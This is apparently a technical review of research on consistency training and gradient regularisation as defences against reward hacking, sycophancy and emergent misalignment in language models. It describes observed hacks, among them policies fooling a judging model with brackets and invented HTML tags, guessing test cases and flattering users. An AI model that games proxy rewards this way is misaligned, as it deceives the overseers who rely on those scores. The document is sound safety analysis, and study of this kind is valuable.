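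Results vary widely around the averages. For example, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. Africa and Mani therefore rely on the share of runs in which a fault decreased. But this measure counts a run with no change as one in which the fault did not decrease, so a model that flattered every time both before and after training would count as evidence that consistency training makes sycophancy worse.

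The rise in sycophancy from the five self-labelling methods also seems to come mostly from one model. The methods raised sycophancy by an average of 4.1 points across five models. They raised it by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction training, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. If these figures describe the same runs, sycophancy rose by only about 0.3 points on average in the other three models.

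ACT and BCT produced the largest changes, but they may have damaged the models. Average accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, was 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. A model that can barely answer exam questions may also be unable to cheat well, so some of the fall in reward hacking could come from lost ability. It's hard to say how much, because the capability tables conflict. One table appears to group the same self-labelling runs by base model, but its averages are between 25% and 42%, which can't combine to give 52%.

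### Does choosing among answers cause the effect?

The parameter k is the number of candidate answers the model generates for each prompt before one is selected as the target. The default is 3. Africa and Mani prove that selecting the highest-scoring candidate increases a fault if faulty answers tend to score higher, and reduces it if they tend to score lower. The effect grows with k. For example, a model might flatter in 70% of its answers to a prompt, with k = 3. If the score always ranks flattery above criticism, the selected answer is flattering unless all three candidates are critical, so the probability of flattery is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. If the score always ranks flattery below criticism, the selected answer is flattering only when all three candidates are, so the probability is 0.7³, or 34%. If the score is unrelated to flattery, the probability stays at 70%.

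In the experiments the scores carried little information about the faults. The rate of misbehaviour usually differed by less than 10 points between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. When they varied k from 1 to 16 on Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking did not fall steadily as k rose. Self-rewarding reduced it by 22.0% at k = 1, where there is no selection at all, by nothing at k = 8 and by 7.3% at k = 16. Diverse decoding reduced it by 14.6% at k = 1 but increased it by 9.8% at k = 2. (These are probably relative changes. The starting rate was 22.8%, and a related experiment reports a fall of 39.0%, which can't be in percentage points.)

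They conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training distribution, meaning that a model changes when it trains on its own answers, whether or not anyone selects among them. The greedy control supports this for two of the faults, since it reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. It left sycophancy almost unchanged, so they attribute the rise in sycophancy to the selection and refinement steps.

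One further test makes me put more weight on that last step than I otherwise would. When an outside reward model chose among the candidates, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points. However, self-refinement and self-rewarding, which don't choose among several candidates, had the largest rises of the five self-labelling methods, and this counts against the attribution. Only multi-view training differed significantly from the control (p = 0.042), and that difference would not remain significant after correcting for five comparisons.

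### Stable and unstable faults

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between reward hacking and sycophancy to how consistently each fault appears. The models' reward hacks varied a lot. Some repeated identical questions to inflate a count, and others tried to guess the test cases. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise. Training for consistency should remove a fault that appears erratically and preserve one that appears every time.

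The evidence for this explanation comes from labels that the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned Llama models gave to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' labels was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because the divergence measures how two models differ, while the explanation concerns how one model varies across samples or prompts.

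The results on the 70B models don't fit the explanation well. Across the ten runs with the five self-labelling methods, reward hacking never fell and rose by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell every time, by an average of 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make cheating a stable fault. But one would expect larger models to be more coherent in their emergent misalignment too, and it fell. With one seed per model, the reversal may not hold up, although a rise in all or nearly all of ten runs is hard to dismiss as noise.

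### Why did sycophancy fall in other studies?

The studies with positive results took their training targets from clean prompts that the models already answered well. Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy this way in ordinary Gemma models. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, on-policy consistency training reduced the rate at which models chose the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while fine-tuning on fixed answers reduced it to 11.2%. The researchers state that they assume correct behaviour on one prompt of each pair.

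Africa and Mani attribute the difference to this assumption. Their models were already sycophantic, so the clean answers often contained the fault. That explanation fits the self-labelling methods, whose targets all come from the faulty model, but I find it less convincing for ACT and BCT. In their example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. A model that carried its answer over to the wrapped prompt would correct the user.

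The implementation may be the reason instead. According to the appendix, both methods compared the two prompts only over the tokens they share at the end. In the example, the wrapped prompt ends by asking whether the user is right and the clean one ends with the numbers, so they share little more than the markers that close the user's turn. Training would then barely constrain the answer, and the low MMLU scores suggest that it did other damage.

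The choice of perturbation matters as much as the choice of target, because a fault can persist under one perturbation and disappear under another. Resampling doesn't remove sycophancy, since the user's opinion is still in the prompt, but deleting the opinion should. In the poem example, suppose the three honest answers came from the versions that did not mention who wrote the poem. Training towards the majority answer would produce flattery 100% of the time, while training towards those three would eliminate it. If consistency training succeeds, a fault will be about as common afterwards as it was in the training targets.

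An experiment that Africa supervised supports this reading. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah also began with deliberately misaligned models, but inoculation prompting had confined the bad behaviour to one system prompt. Without that prompt, the models almost never misbehaved. As the previous section described, using BCT to train them towards the answers they gave without the prompt almost eliminated the misbehaviour with it. Even when the system prompt told the trained models that they were malicious, evil assistants, they misbehaved in only about 11–17% of answers, compared with 60.1% for the original models before any of this training.

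### The nearest thing to a replication

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, from October 2026, cites Africa and Mani's result but uses two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It compares BCT, ACT, AttCT and a reinforcement learning method that trains the model to choose the suggested answer equally often with and without the suggestion. All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion of the kind used in training. Sycophancy therefore did not rise, but the study does not test Africa and Mani's finding because its models had no induced fault.

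BCT trained Gemma to repeat some of its own mistakes. The suggestion was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions. On 144 of those, Gemma's own answer without the suggestion, which BCT uses as the target, disagreed with the suggestion and was therefore wrong. In tests, correct suggestions lost at least as much influence as wrong ones when both came before the answer options.

The researchers tried to repair the targets using the correct labels. They kept right answers, corrected wrong ones where the suggestion was right, and dropped the rest. On Gemma, this weakened the response to correct and wrong suggestions by similar amounts, so it didn't teach the model when to follow a suggestion. Both effects were smaller than BCT's. A control that trained on the model's own answers with no suggestion in the prompt achieved two-thirds of BCT's reduction on Gemma but made Llama follow suggestions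 more, which fits Africa and Mani's view that self-training alone can shift behaviour in either direction.

### Limits and recommendations

Africa and Mani induced all their faults artificially, and they leave open whether these are good stand-ins for faults that arise in ordinary training. Language models also judged many of the answers, including those for emergent misalignment and sycophancy. When the judge's cut-off for emergent misalignment was moved from 20 to 40 on its 100-point scale, the fault still fell in at least 96% of the 75 rescored runs. The result therefore doesn't depend on a lucky cut-off, but the judge could still be systematically wrong. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. They expect it to be a coherent fault, so consistency training could presumably preserve it.

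They recommend fixing coherent faults such as sycophancy first, with supervised training or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their main evidence is the contrast between the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. But the remedy depends on the quality of its proxy reward, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that optimising a reward model can itself increase sycophancy.

They also advise against treating a larger k as a safeguard, and recommend attacking the model again after consistency training, especially when moving to a larger model. In one of their own checks, the average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests where a lower score is safer, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. (In one appendix passage, they reverse the scale and call this an improvement.) Predicting which consistency methods will cause misalignment remains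 an open problem, and AISI includes it in the research agenda of its Alignment Project.

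## Why might a penalty on the parameter gradient keep a proxy reward accurate?

All the methods described so far limit how a policy responds to its input. Gradient regularisation (GR) limits the parameter gradient instead. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the proxy reward is likely to be accurate. Ackermann and colleagues let the policy move further but steer it towards flat optima, arguing that a proxy tends to be more accurate there than at sharp ones. The developer maximises

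E[r(x, y)] − (γ/2) · ‖∇E[r(x, y)]‖²,

where E[r(x, y)] is the expected proxy reward, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty contains no information about the proxy's mistakes, so the claim that it keeps the proxy accurate needs a separate argument.

### Computing the penalty from two gradients

Let L(θ) be minus the expected proxy reward at weights θ, so that training minimises L. Let g be its gradient and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient of the penalty is γHg. H has a row for every weight, so no one can store it for a language model, but training needs only the product Hg. A small step along g gives

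∇L(θ + εg) = g + εHg + terms of order ε²,

so Hg is approximately the difference between the two gradients divided by ε. The update therefore uses

g + γ · [∇L(θ + εg) − g] / ε.

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) recommend this forward finite difference in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*. It requires one extra gradient computation and no double backpropagation. The constant in front of γ differs by a factor of up to four between the objective, update rule and code of Ackermann and colleagues. The version above follows their code.

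The effect is easiest to see on a loss with a single weight, L = hθ²/2, where h is the curvature. The gradient is hθ. At the shifted weight θ + εhθ it is hθ + εh²θ, so the difference divided by ε is h²θ. The effective gradient is

(h + γh²) · θ.

With γ = 0.01, the penalty doubles the gradient from 100θ to 200θ when h = 100, but increases it by only 1% when h = 1. The penalty therefore acts mostly on sharp directions. The minimum stays at θ = 0, but if there are many minima, the penalty can change which one training reaches.

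The step size ε makes no difference on a quadratic loss, but it does in real networks, because the finite difference averages the curvature along the step. Karakida and colleagues found that a fairly large ε, around 0.1, gave image classifiers better test accuracy than the exact derivative did.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation and ordinary gradient descent

If γ = ε, the two copies of g in the update cancel, leaving the gradient at the shifted weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses almost the same update. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. It minimises

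max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e),

where e is a change to the weights. To first order, the worst change points along g. SAM therefore shifts the weights a distance ρ in that direction, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Finite-difference GR with γ = ε differs only in shifting the weights by ε‖g‖ instead of a fixed distance.

Ackermann and colleagues set both γ and ε to 0.001 in their maths experiments, which, according to their code, made their method SAM with a variable step length. They capped ‖g‖ at 10, so the parameter shift was never longer than 0.01. In a separate summarisation test, a shift with the same ε still typically changed the probabilities of the sampled responses by about 25%.

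Ordinary gradient descent already applies a weak form of the penalty. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) showed that gradient descent with learning rate η follows continuous descent on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² more closely than continuous descent on L. For the one-weight loss, a step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, while continuous descent on L for the same time multiplies it by exp(−ηh), or about 1 − ηh + η²h²/2. The extra term raises the curvature to h + ηh²/2, which contributes −η²h²/2 to the multiplier and cancels the difference. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the coefficient η/4 as a known value for testing an estimator.

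This implicit penalty corresponds to γ = η/2. With the learning rate of 0.000005 that Ackermann and colleagues used for GR, it would be 400 times weaker than their explicit penalty of 0.001. The comparison is rough because they trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Barrett and Dherin's derivation also assumes that each gradient uses all the training data. For stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches, they offer experiments but no proof.

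### What reusing the rollouts leaves out

The expected reward at the shifted weights depends on the responses the shifted policy would produce. Ackermann and colleagues avoid sampling these responses by computing both gradients from the same rollouts. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias, which can be large.

Take a policy that chooses between two answers and earns a reward of 1 for one of them, which it gives with probability p. The baseline is the average reward, also p. Suppose the shift changes the probability to p′. The gradient with respect to the logit, computed from the old rollouts, is

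p(1 − p)(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p·p′ = p(1 − p).

The result doesn't depend on p′, so the two gradients are identical and the penalty disappears. A language model's responses have many tokens and its logits depend non-linearly on the weights, so some curvature remains. But it isn't the full curvature of the expected reward, which the theory below concerns.

Sampling new rollouts removes the bias, but it nearly doubles the running time and makes the gradient noisier. The update divides by ε, which amplifies the noise. With γ = 0.03 and ε = 0.001, a setting from one of their parameter sweeps, the update is 30 times the second gradient minus 29 times the first, so any noise the two gradients don't share is magnified about thirtyfold.

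### From flat optima to an accurate proxy

Ackermann and colleagues treat a response as a point in a continuous space. The policy computes an average response μ(x) and adds Gaussian noise Z, as many robot controllers do. Suppose the policy is at a flat optimum, where no weight change of length ρ or less reduces the expected proxy reward by more than Δ.

A small weight change e moves the average response by about J_θ·e, where J_θ is the parameter Jacobian of μ. If a policy keeps its reward when its weights change slightly, it should therefore also keep its reward when its responses shift. Lee and Yoon (2025) make this link in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulation, an agent had to get past two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. An agent trained with PPO tended to take the shortest path, where a slight movement error could cause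 a collision. With SAM added, the agent kept a safer distance.

Let D be the length of the response shifts that the policy survives, again losing at most Δ. Ackermann and colleagues also assume that the proxy is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most κ per unit of distance. The slope of the proxy at the average response is then at most

G = Δ/D + κD/2 + κ·E‖Z‖.

Two responses form a *sharp pair* if they are within a distance d of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. The proxy reward must then have a slope above K/d somewhere between them. The slope can't exceed K/d within a distance s = (K/d − G)/κ of the average response, so at least one of the two responses must be farther than s from the average. The probability of drawing a sharp pair is therefore at most 2·P(‖Z‖ > s).

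Suppose responses vary along one dimension with noise of standard deviation 1, and let κ = 1, D = 0.2, d = 0.2 and K = 1. If Δ = 0.02, the slope is at most about 1.0, s is about 4.0, and at most 0.013% of pairs are sharp. If Δ = 0.4, s falls to 2.1 and up to 7.1% of pairs can be sharp.

Sharp pairs cause the proxy to mispredict human preferences. The usual measure of such errors is the Bradley–Terry loss,

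−E[log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))],

where the policy being trained generates pairs of responses, y_w is the one that annotators prefer, and y_l is the other. Even the true reward has a positive loss, because annotators' choices are partly random. The proxy's excess loss is the amount by which it exceeds that minimum. For one pair, it equals the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the one that the proxy predicts.

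Now assume that the true reward is Lipschitz, changing by at most c per unit of distance. The true rewards of a sharp pair then differ by at most cd, so annotators prefer either response with probability at most σ(cd). The proxy predicts a probability above σ(K) for one of them. The KL divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, so if K > cd,

excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(cd))² · P(sharp pair).

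With K = 1 and cd = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.525, and the bound is 0.085 times the share of sharp pairs. If 7% of pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.006. This minimum is small compared with 0.693, the total loss of a reward model that gives every response the same score. Even with a very large K and a constant true reward, the factor multiplying the share of sharp pairs can't exceed 0.5.

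### Weak points in the argument

The final inequality shows that sharp pairs make the proxy inaccurate, but a developer needs to know that a proxy without sharp pairs is accurate. Removing the sharp pairs reduces the lower bound on the loss to zero, but the actual loss can stay high. For example, a proxy that gives every response the same score has no sharp pairs but is useless as a guide.

The link from weights to responses also has an error in its radius. Lee and Yoon show that a weight change of length ρ moves the average response by at most ‖J_θ‖·ρ, then conclude that the policy is robust to every shift of that length. That doesn't follow, because weight changes of length ρ may be unable to produce some of those shifts. A guarantee needs the smallest singular value of J_θ, the factor for the direction in which weight changes move the response least. Suppose J_θ is diagonal with entries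 10 and 0.1, and ρ is 0.1. The published bound allows a radius of up to 1, but the guaranteed radius is 0.01. The reward could collapse when the second coordinate moves by 0.02, and the flatness condition would still hold. Ackermann and colleagues use the same step. Their proof can be repaired because they assume that J_θ has full row rank, which makes its smallest singular value positive, but the repair makes Δ/D 100 times larger in this example.

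Under the same assumptions, flatness contributes very little. At a maximum for one prompt, the parameter gradient is zero. Full row rank means that weight changes can move the average response in every direction, so the slope of the noise-averaged proxy must also be zero. The terms Δ/D and κD/2 then drop out of G at every maximum, flat or sharp. In the numerical example, smoothness alone limits the fall in reward to κD²/2 = 0.02, so the case with Δ = 0.4 can't occur at a maximum.

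Flatness could still matter before training converges, or when nonzero slopes for different prompts cancel in the average. For one prompt, the slope of the noise-averaged proxy is at most the norm of the parameter gradient divided by the smallest singular value of J_θ. A small gradient for each prompt would therefore limit the slope, but GR penalises the gradient of a whole batch.

The assumptions describe language poorly. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, so it has no average response to which it adds noise. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to connect the theory to language models. The smoothness assumption is also a problem. If a few extra brackets can change a judging model's verdict, the proxy reward changes abruptly, κ is enormous, and the bound on sharp pairs becomes useless for the formatting hacks that motivate it.

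The true reward may not be Lipschitz either. Changing the last digit of a maths answer can make it wrong, so an accurate proxy should score the two versions very differently. The argument implies that training should avoid such regions, although the proxy is accurate there. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps in the model's hidden space, and accept that the assumption depends on this choice. Distance by meaning suits formatting hacks, since two versions of a wrong answer with different brackets are close together but get different scores. It doesn't suit sycophancy, because agreeing with the user and correcting the user are far apart in meaning, so a proxy can score agreement much higher without giving very different scores to any two nearby responses.

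Images have a fairly natural measure of distance, so a developer can directly make the proxy reward less sensitive to small changes in an image. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces a generated image's reward with the lowest reward among nearby images, and combines this with worst-case changes to the generator's weights. Using both methods reduced reward hacking more than using either alone, which suggests that making the reward less sensitive to weight changes doesn't fully substitute for making it less sensitive to image changes. Neither method limits the generator's sensitivity to its prompt.

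### Flat but wrong optima

Ackermann and colleagues concede that if the proxy reward has a flat but incorrect maximum, GR may favour it and could even cause reward hacking, though they didn't observe this in their experiments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies* argues more generally that the distinction between reward hacks and honest solutions is a human one, not one built into the model or the reward function, so there is little reason to expect hacks to break more easily than honest solutions when the weights change.

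The small policy from the earlier sections has a flat but wrong optimum. Suppose the proxy rewards agreement with the user. At the wrapped prompt (1, −1), the policy agrees with probability p = 0.731. The parameter gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks as p moves from one half towards 1, so the exact penalty pushes the policy towards more agreement. With γ = 1, it increases the effective gradient by 18%. If the policy agreed only 10% of the time, the same penalty would reduce the gradient by 14%. In this example GR slows the learning of rare behaviour and speeds up the learning of common behaviour, whether or not the behaviour is a hack. That would help against hacks that the policy seldom produces at first, such as odd formatting, but not against a habit it already has.

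This also limits what a developer can learn from watching the gradient. Karakida and colleagues point out that the gradient norm goes to zero whenever a model reaches zero training loss, so its value after training does little to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the gradient norm can also reach zero on a prompt because every rollout exploits the proxy equally well.

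### Does a small parameter gradient mean low input sensitivity?

There is a real connection between the two quantities, and it comes from the multiplication in a network's first layer. Suppose the layer computes z = Wx, and later layers turn z into an output f. Let u be the derivative of f with respect to z. The gradient with respect to W is uxᵀ, with norm |u|·|x|. The gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀu, with norm at most ‖W‖·|u|. Therefore

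|input gradient| ≤ ‖W‖ · |weight gradient| / |x|.

In the small policy at (1, 0), W is (2, 3), with norm 3.606, and the gradient of P(A) with respect to the weights has norm 0.105. The bound is 0.379, which equals the norm of the input gradient because this layer has only one output.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this inequality to explain why flat minima generalise well. They studied single-output models that fit every training example perfectly under a squared-error loss. At such a solution, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, their measure of sharpness, equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A flat solution therefore has a small average input gradient on the training data, as long as the first layer's weights are not too large and the inputs are not too small. They trained a fully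 connected network on pictures of clothing and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes, and found that the weight gradients and input gradients of the resulting networks were strongly correlated.

This result gives some reason to expect that a method that finds flat optima will also make a model somewhat smoother around its training inputs. But it doesn't justify inferring low input sensitivity from a small gradient norm during reinforcement learning, because Ma and Ying's bound uses the gradient of the model's output on each example, whereas GR penalises the gradient of the training objective, averaged over a batch.

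The gradient averaged over a batch can be zero however sensitive the policy is to the user's opinion. Suppose a batch contains two prompts with no evidence, and the proxy rewards answer A on both. The user says A on the first prompt and B on the second, and the small policy gives A probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047 respectively. Raising the weight on the user's opinion helps on the first prompt exactly as much as it hurts on the second, so the batch gradient is zero. The gradient and the penalty stay zero whatever that weight is, even though the user's opinion determines the answer.

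Sharpness also depends on the size of the weights, because rescaling them can change the sharpness of a solution without changing the function. In Barrett and Dherin's two-weight model f(x) = abx, with x = 1 and a target of 1, both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 fit perfectly. The curvatures sum to 2 at the first solution and to about 100 at the second, but the two models respond identically to every input. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, addresses this known problem by reworking Ma and Ying's argument with a measure of sharpness that removes such symmetries.

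The first weights in a language model are the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If no token appears twice in a prompt, each row of the table that the prompt uses receives the derivative for exactly one position. If the model also doesn't reuse the table as its output layer, the gradient of an output with respect to the table has the same norm as its gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings. Penalising this part of the gradient for one prompt at a time would then be equivalent to penalising the input derivative. But Ackermann and colleagues leave the embedding layer out of the weight shift, which removes the table's gradient from the penalty. They do this because including the layer made training less stable. They measured gradient norms, sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss, but not how much a policy's answers change when its prompt changes.

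## How much did gradient regularisation reduce reward hacking in experiments?

The theory behind GR describes language models poorly, so the case for GR depends on experiments. Ackermann and colleagues tested it with all three kinds of proxy reward: a reward model, a set of rules and a judging model. GR beat a KL penalty in nearly every comparison, and it helped most where the policy learned to fool the judging model. All the policies were small, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers measured or penalised the parameter gradient, never the policy's sensitivity to its input.

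### Tracking the proxy's errors

To measure how wrong a proxy reward is, researchers need the true reward for whatever the policy writes. For TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human summaries, Ackermann and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward. They used it to label the better summary in each of 278,496 pairs, then trained a smaller reward model on those labels. They trained the policy on the smaller model's rewards and could score any new summary with the larger one. For the policy's training they used GRPO, a standard method that compares each rollout's reward with the average over several rollouts on the same prompt.

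The researchers followed one run of Pythia 1B, an open research model, and recorded the norm of the parameter gradient throughout. To estimate sharpness, they tried 32 random changes to the weights and took the largest fall in reward. They also generated pairs of summaries with the current policy, used the larger reward model to choose the better summary in each pair, and computed the smaller reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs.

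Each training period in the run lasted 200 steps. At the start of each period, the gradient norm jumped and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss fell together.

One run can't show that the smaller gradient made the proxy more accurate, since all three quantities may follow how fast the policy is changing. The sharpness estimate is also crude, because 32 random directions among a billion are unlikely to include one along which the reward falls steeply. The loss reported is the total loss rather than the excess over the minimum, so it also falls when the policy's summaries become easier to rank.

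A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers varied the penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the same task with GR at several strengths and measured the loss on 4,096 pairs. Stronger GR gave a lower loss, and with strong GR the loss dropped below its value before reinforcement learning, which they never saw with a KL penalty. Easier pairs could still explain part of the drop.

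### Moving the reference policy

*Reference Resets* periodically replace the KL penalty's reference π₀ with the current policy, usually every 200 steps in these experiments, which returns the penalty to zero. Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2025 to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward late in training. Ackermann and colleagues instead used resets to train well past the point where the reward levels off. Gradient descent already penalises the parameter gradient weakly, and they argue that this implicit penalty acts mostly late in training.

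The table gives the percentage of test posts on which the larger reward model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | GRPO with Reference Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
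| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points on three of the models but made no difference on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Pythia 1B with resets beat Pythia 2.8B with a fixed reference. Resets helped DPO little or not at all. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains directly on preference pairs without a reward model, so it has no sharp reward peaks to avoid.

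Resets might work merely by weakening the KL penalty. With price β and reward r, the best policy in the first period is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). That policy is the next reference, so the best policy in the second period is proportional to π₀ · exp(2r/β), and after k periods it is proportional to

π₀ · exp(k·r/β).

This is also the best policy under a fixed reference with the smaller penalty weight β/k. Five periods at β = 0.3 should therefore match ordinary training at β = 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on Pythia 1B, the proxy rewards were roughly equal, but the true reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β matched the resets. Gradually lowering β to β/k in the k-th period helped but did not match them either.

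These results rule out a weaker penalty as the full explanation, but they don't establish that resets work through the gradient. The researchers' own explanation for the gradual schedule's shortfall doesn't involve the gradient. They say the KL penalty after each reset keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous period. In an appendix, Pythia 1B with explicit GR on the same task reached at most 58.4% in a single run, below the 62.2% of the KL penalty and far below the 78.1% of resets. The settings may not be fully comparable, but if resets worked mainly by regularising the gradient, a direct penalty on the gradient should do better than that.

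### GR against a reward model

The main test of explicit GR with a reward model used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions such as requests for advice or short pieces of writing. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial OpenAI model, generated the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the final answers against reference answers. Ackermann and colleagues compared GR without a KL penalty to the alternatives on three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The figures are win rates in percent.

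| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning only | GRPO, no regularisation | KL penalty | Reference Resets | GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

GR came first at every model size, leading the KL penalty by 1.6 points on the two smaller models and 6.4 points on the largest.

The researchers ran the whole procedure three times for the 1.5B model, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. GR won 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2% of comparisons in the three runs, the KL penalty won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and Reference Resets won 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. GR beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. But each method's win rate varied by 12 to 20 points between runs, so the larger lead on the 3B model, which comes from a single run, could easily shrink or grow if the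 experiment were repeated.

Resets did slightly better than GR in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. This fits the idea that GR helps by avoiding the reward model's errors, since an accurate model has fewer of them. GR's advantage over resets may therefore disappear as reward models improve.

The comparison looks reasonably fair. Ackermann and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by trying three values on the 1.5B model. The best rate was 0.000005 for GR and 0.000003 for the others, so part of GR's benefit may be that it tolerates larger steps. They list more trial strengths for the KL penalty than for GR, including two for KL and one for GR on the 3B model. But the GR list may be incomplete, because an appendix gives 0.03 as the best strength on the 1.5B model and the list doesn't include that value.

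Early stopping matters more. The researchers ended each run according to its win rate during training, so the table compares the runs at or near their best. Stopping before the policy over-optimises the proxy is itself a defence against reward hacking, and a developer without access to the true judge could not apply it in the same way. The table therefore doesn't show how far each method would have deteriorated with longer training. It also measures success by GPT-4.1 Nano's judgements, including any biases in them.

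### Fooling a judging model

The clearest case of hacking came from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The proxy reward came from a judging model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was given the problem and the correct answer and scored the policy's response for correctness from 1 to 5. Ackermann and colleagues also trained policies with a rule-based reward that compared the final answer with the correct one. Both rewards added the same points for format. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

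| Proxy reward | Policy | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 50.9 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judging model | 0.5B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 26.4 | 42.8 |
| Judging model | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The 1.5B policy started at 37.5% accuracy and finished at 1.9%. Its responses contained many brackets and made-up HTML tags, which earned high scores even though the judge was given the correct answer. This meets Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's strict definition of hacking, because optimising the proxy reduced the true reward below that of the starting policy.

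The 1.5B policy finished well above 37.5% with either the KL penalty or GR, so both methods prevented hacking under the strict definition, but the policy learned more with GR.

Some of that advantage is unrelated to hacking, since GR also beat the KL penalty when the reward was a rule. Comparing each method's accuracy under the two rewards isolates the effect of the judging model. Replacing the rule with the judging model lowered the GR policies' accuracy by about 8 points (8.1 at 0.5B and 7.9 at 1.5B) and the KL policies' accuracy by about 17 (17.9 and 16.9). GR therefore roughly halved the loss from the unreliable judge. Some of the remaining loss may come from random errors in the judge's scores rather than from exploitation.

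The KL baseline could have been stronger. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for the maths tasks and used conservative values from the earlier experiments. They set the KL coefficient to 0.05, half the value that had worked best for the 1.5B model on AlpacaFarm. They also tried two learning rates for GR and for unregularised training, but report no such trial for the KL penalty. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented more hacking, or it might only have slowed learning. The gap of 12 to 16 points is large enough that GR would probably keep some of its lead over a better-tuned baseline.

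A stronger judge can also reduce reward hacking. In a separate test with the 0.5B policy, training with gradient regularisation (GR) and the 1.5B judge reached about the same accuracy as training without GR and with a stronger judge, so a developer can use either GR or a stronger judge.

In the unregularised run, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began, but it also jumped in the summarisation run whenever the reward climbed quickly, and nothing indicates that the model was hacking then. Using the norm to detect hacking would therefore probably produce false alarms during legitimate learning.

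The hack in this experiment is also the kind GR seems best suited to stop, because long strings of brackets are rare in ordinary answers and GR can slow the learning of rare behaviour. None of these experiments tested sycophancy, which many models already show before reinforcement learning, or deliberate exploits such as editing the tests that grade a program. Every task was one prompt followed by one response, and none involved agents that use tools.

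Ackermann and colleagues warn that their theory covers only certain kinds of reward hacking, and advise developers to monitor for the others separately. The February preprint was titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the programme of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, lists the paper under that title. The current version replaces "Prevents" with "Mitigates", which fits the results better because GR policies still lost 8 points with the judging model.

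### Easy points in rule-based rewards

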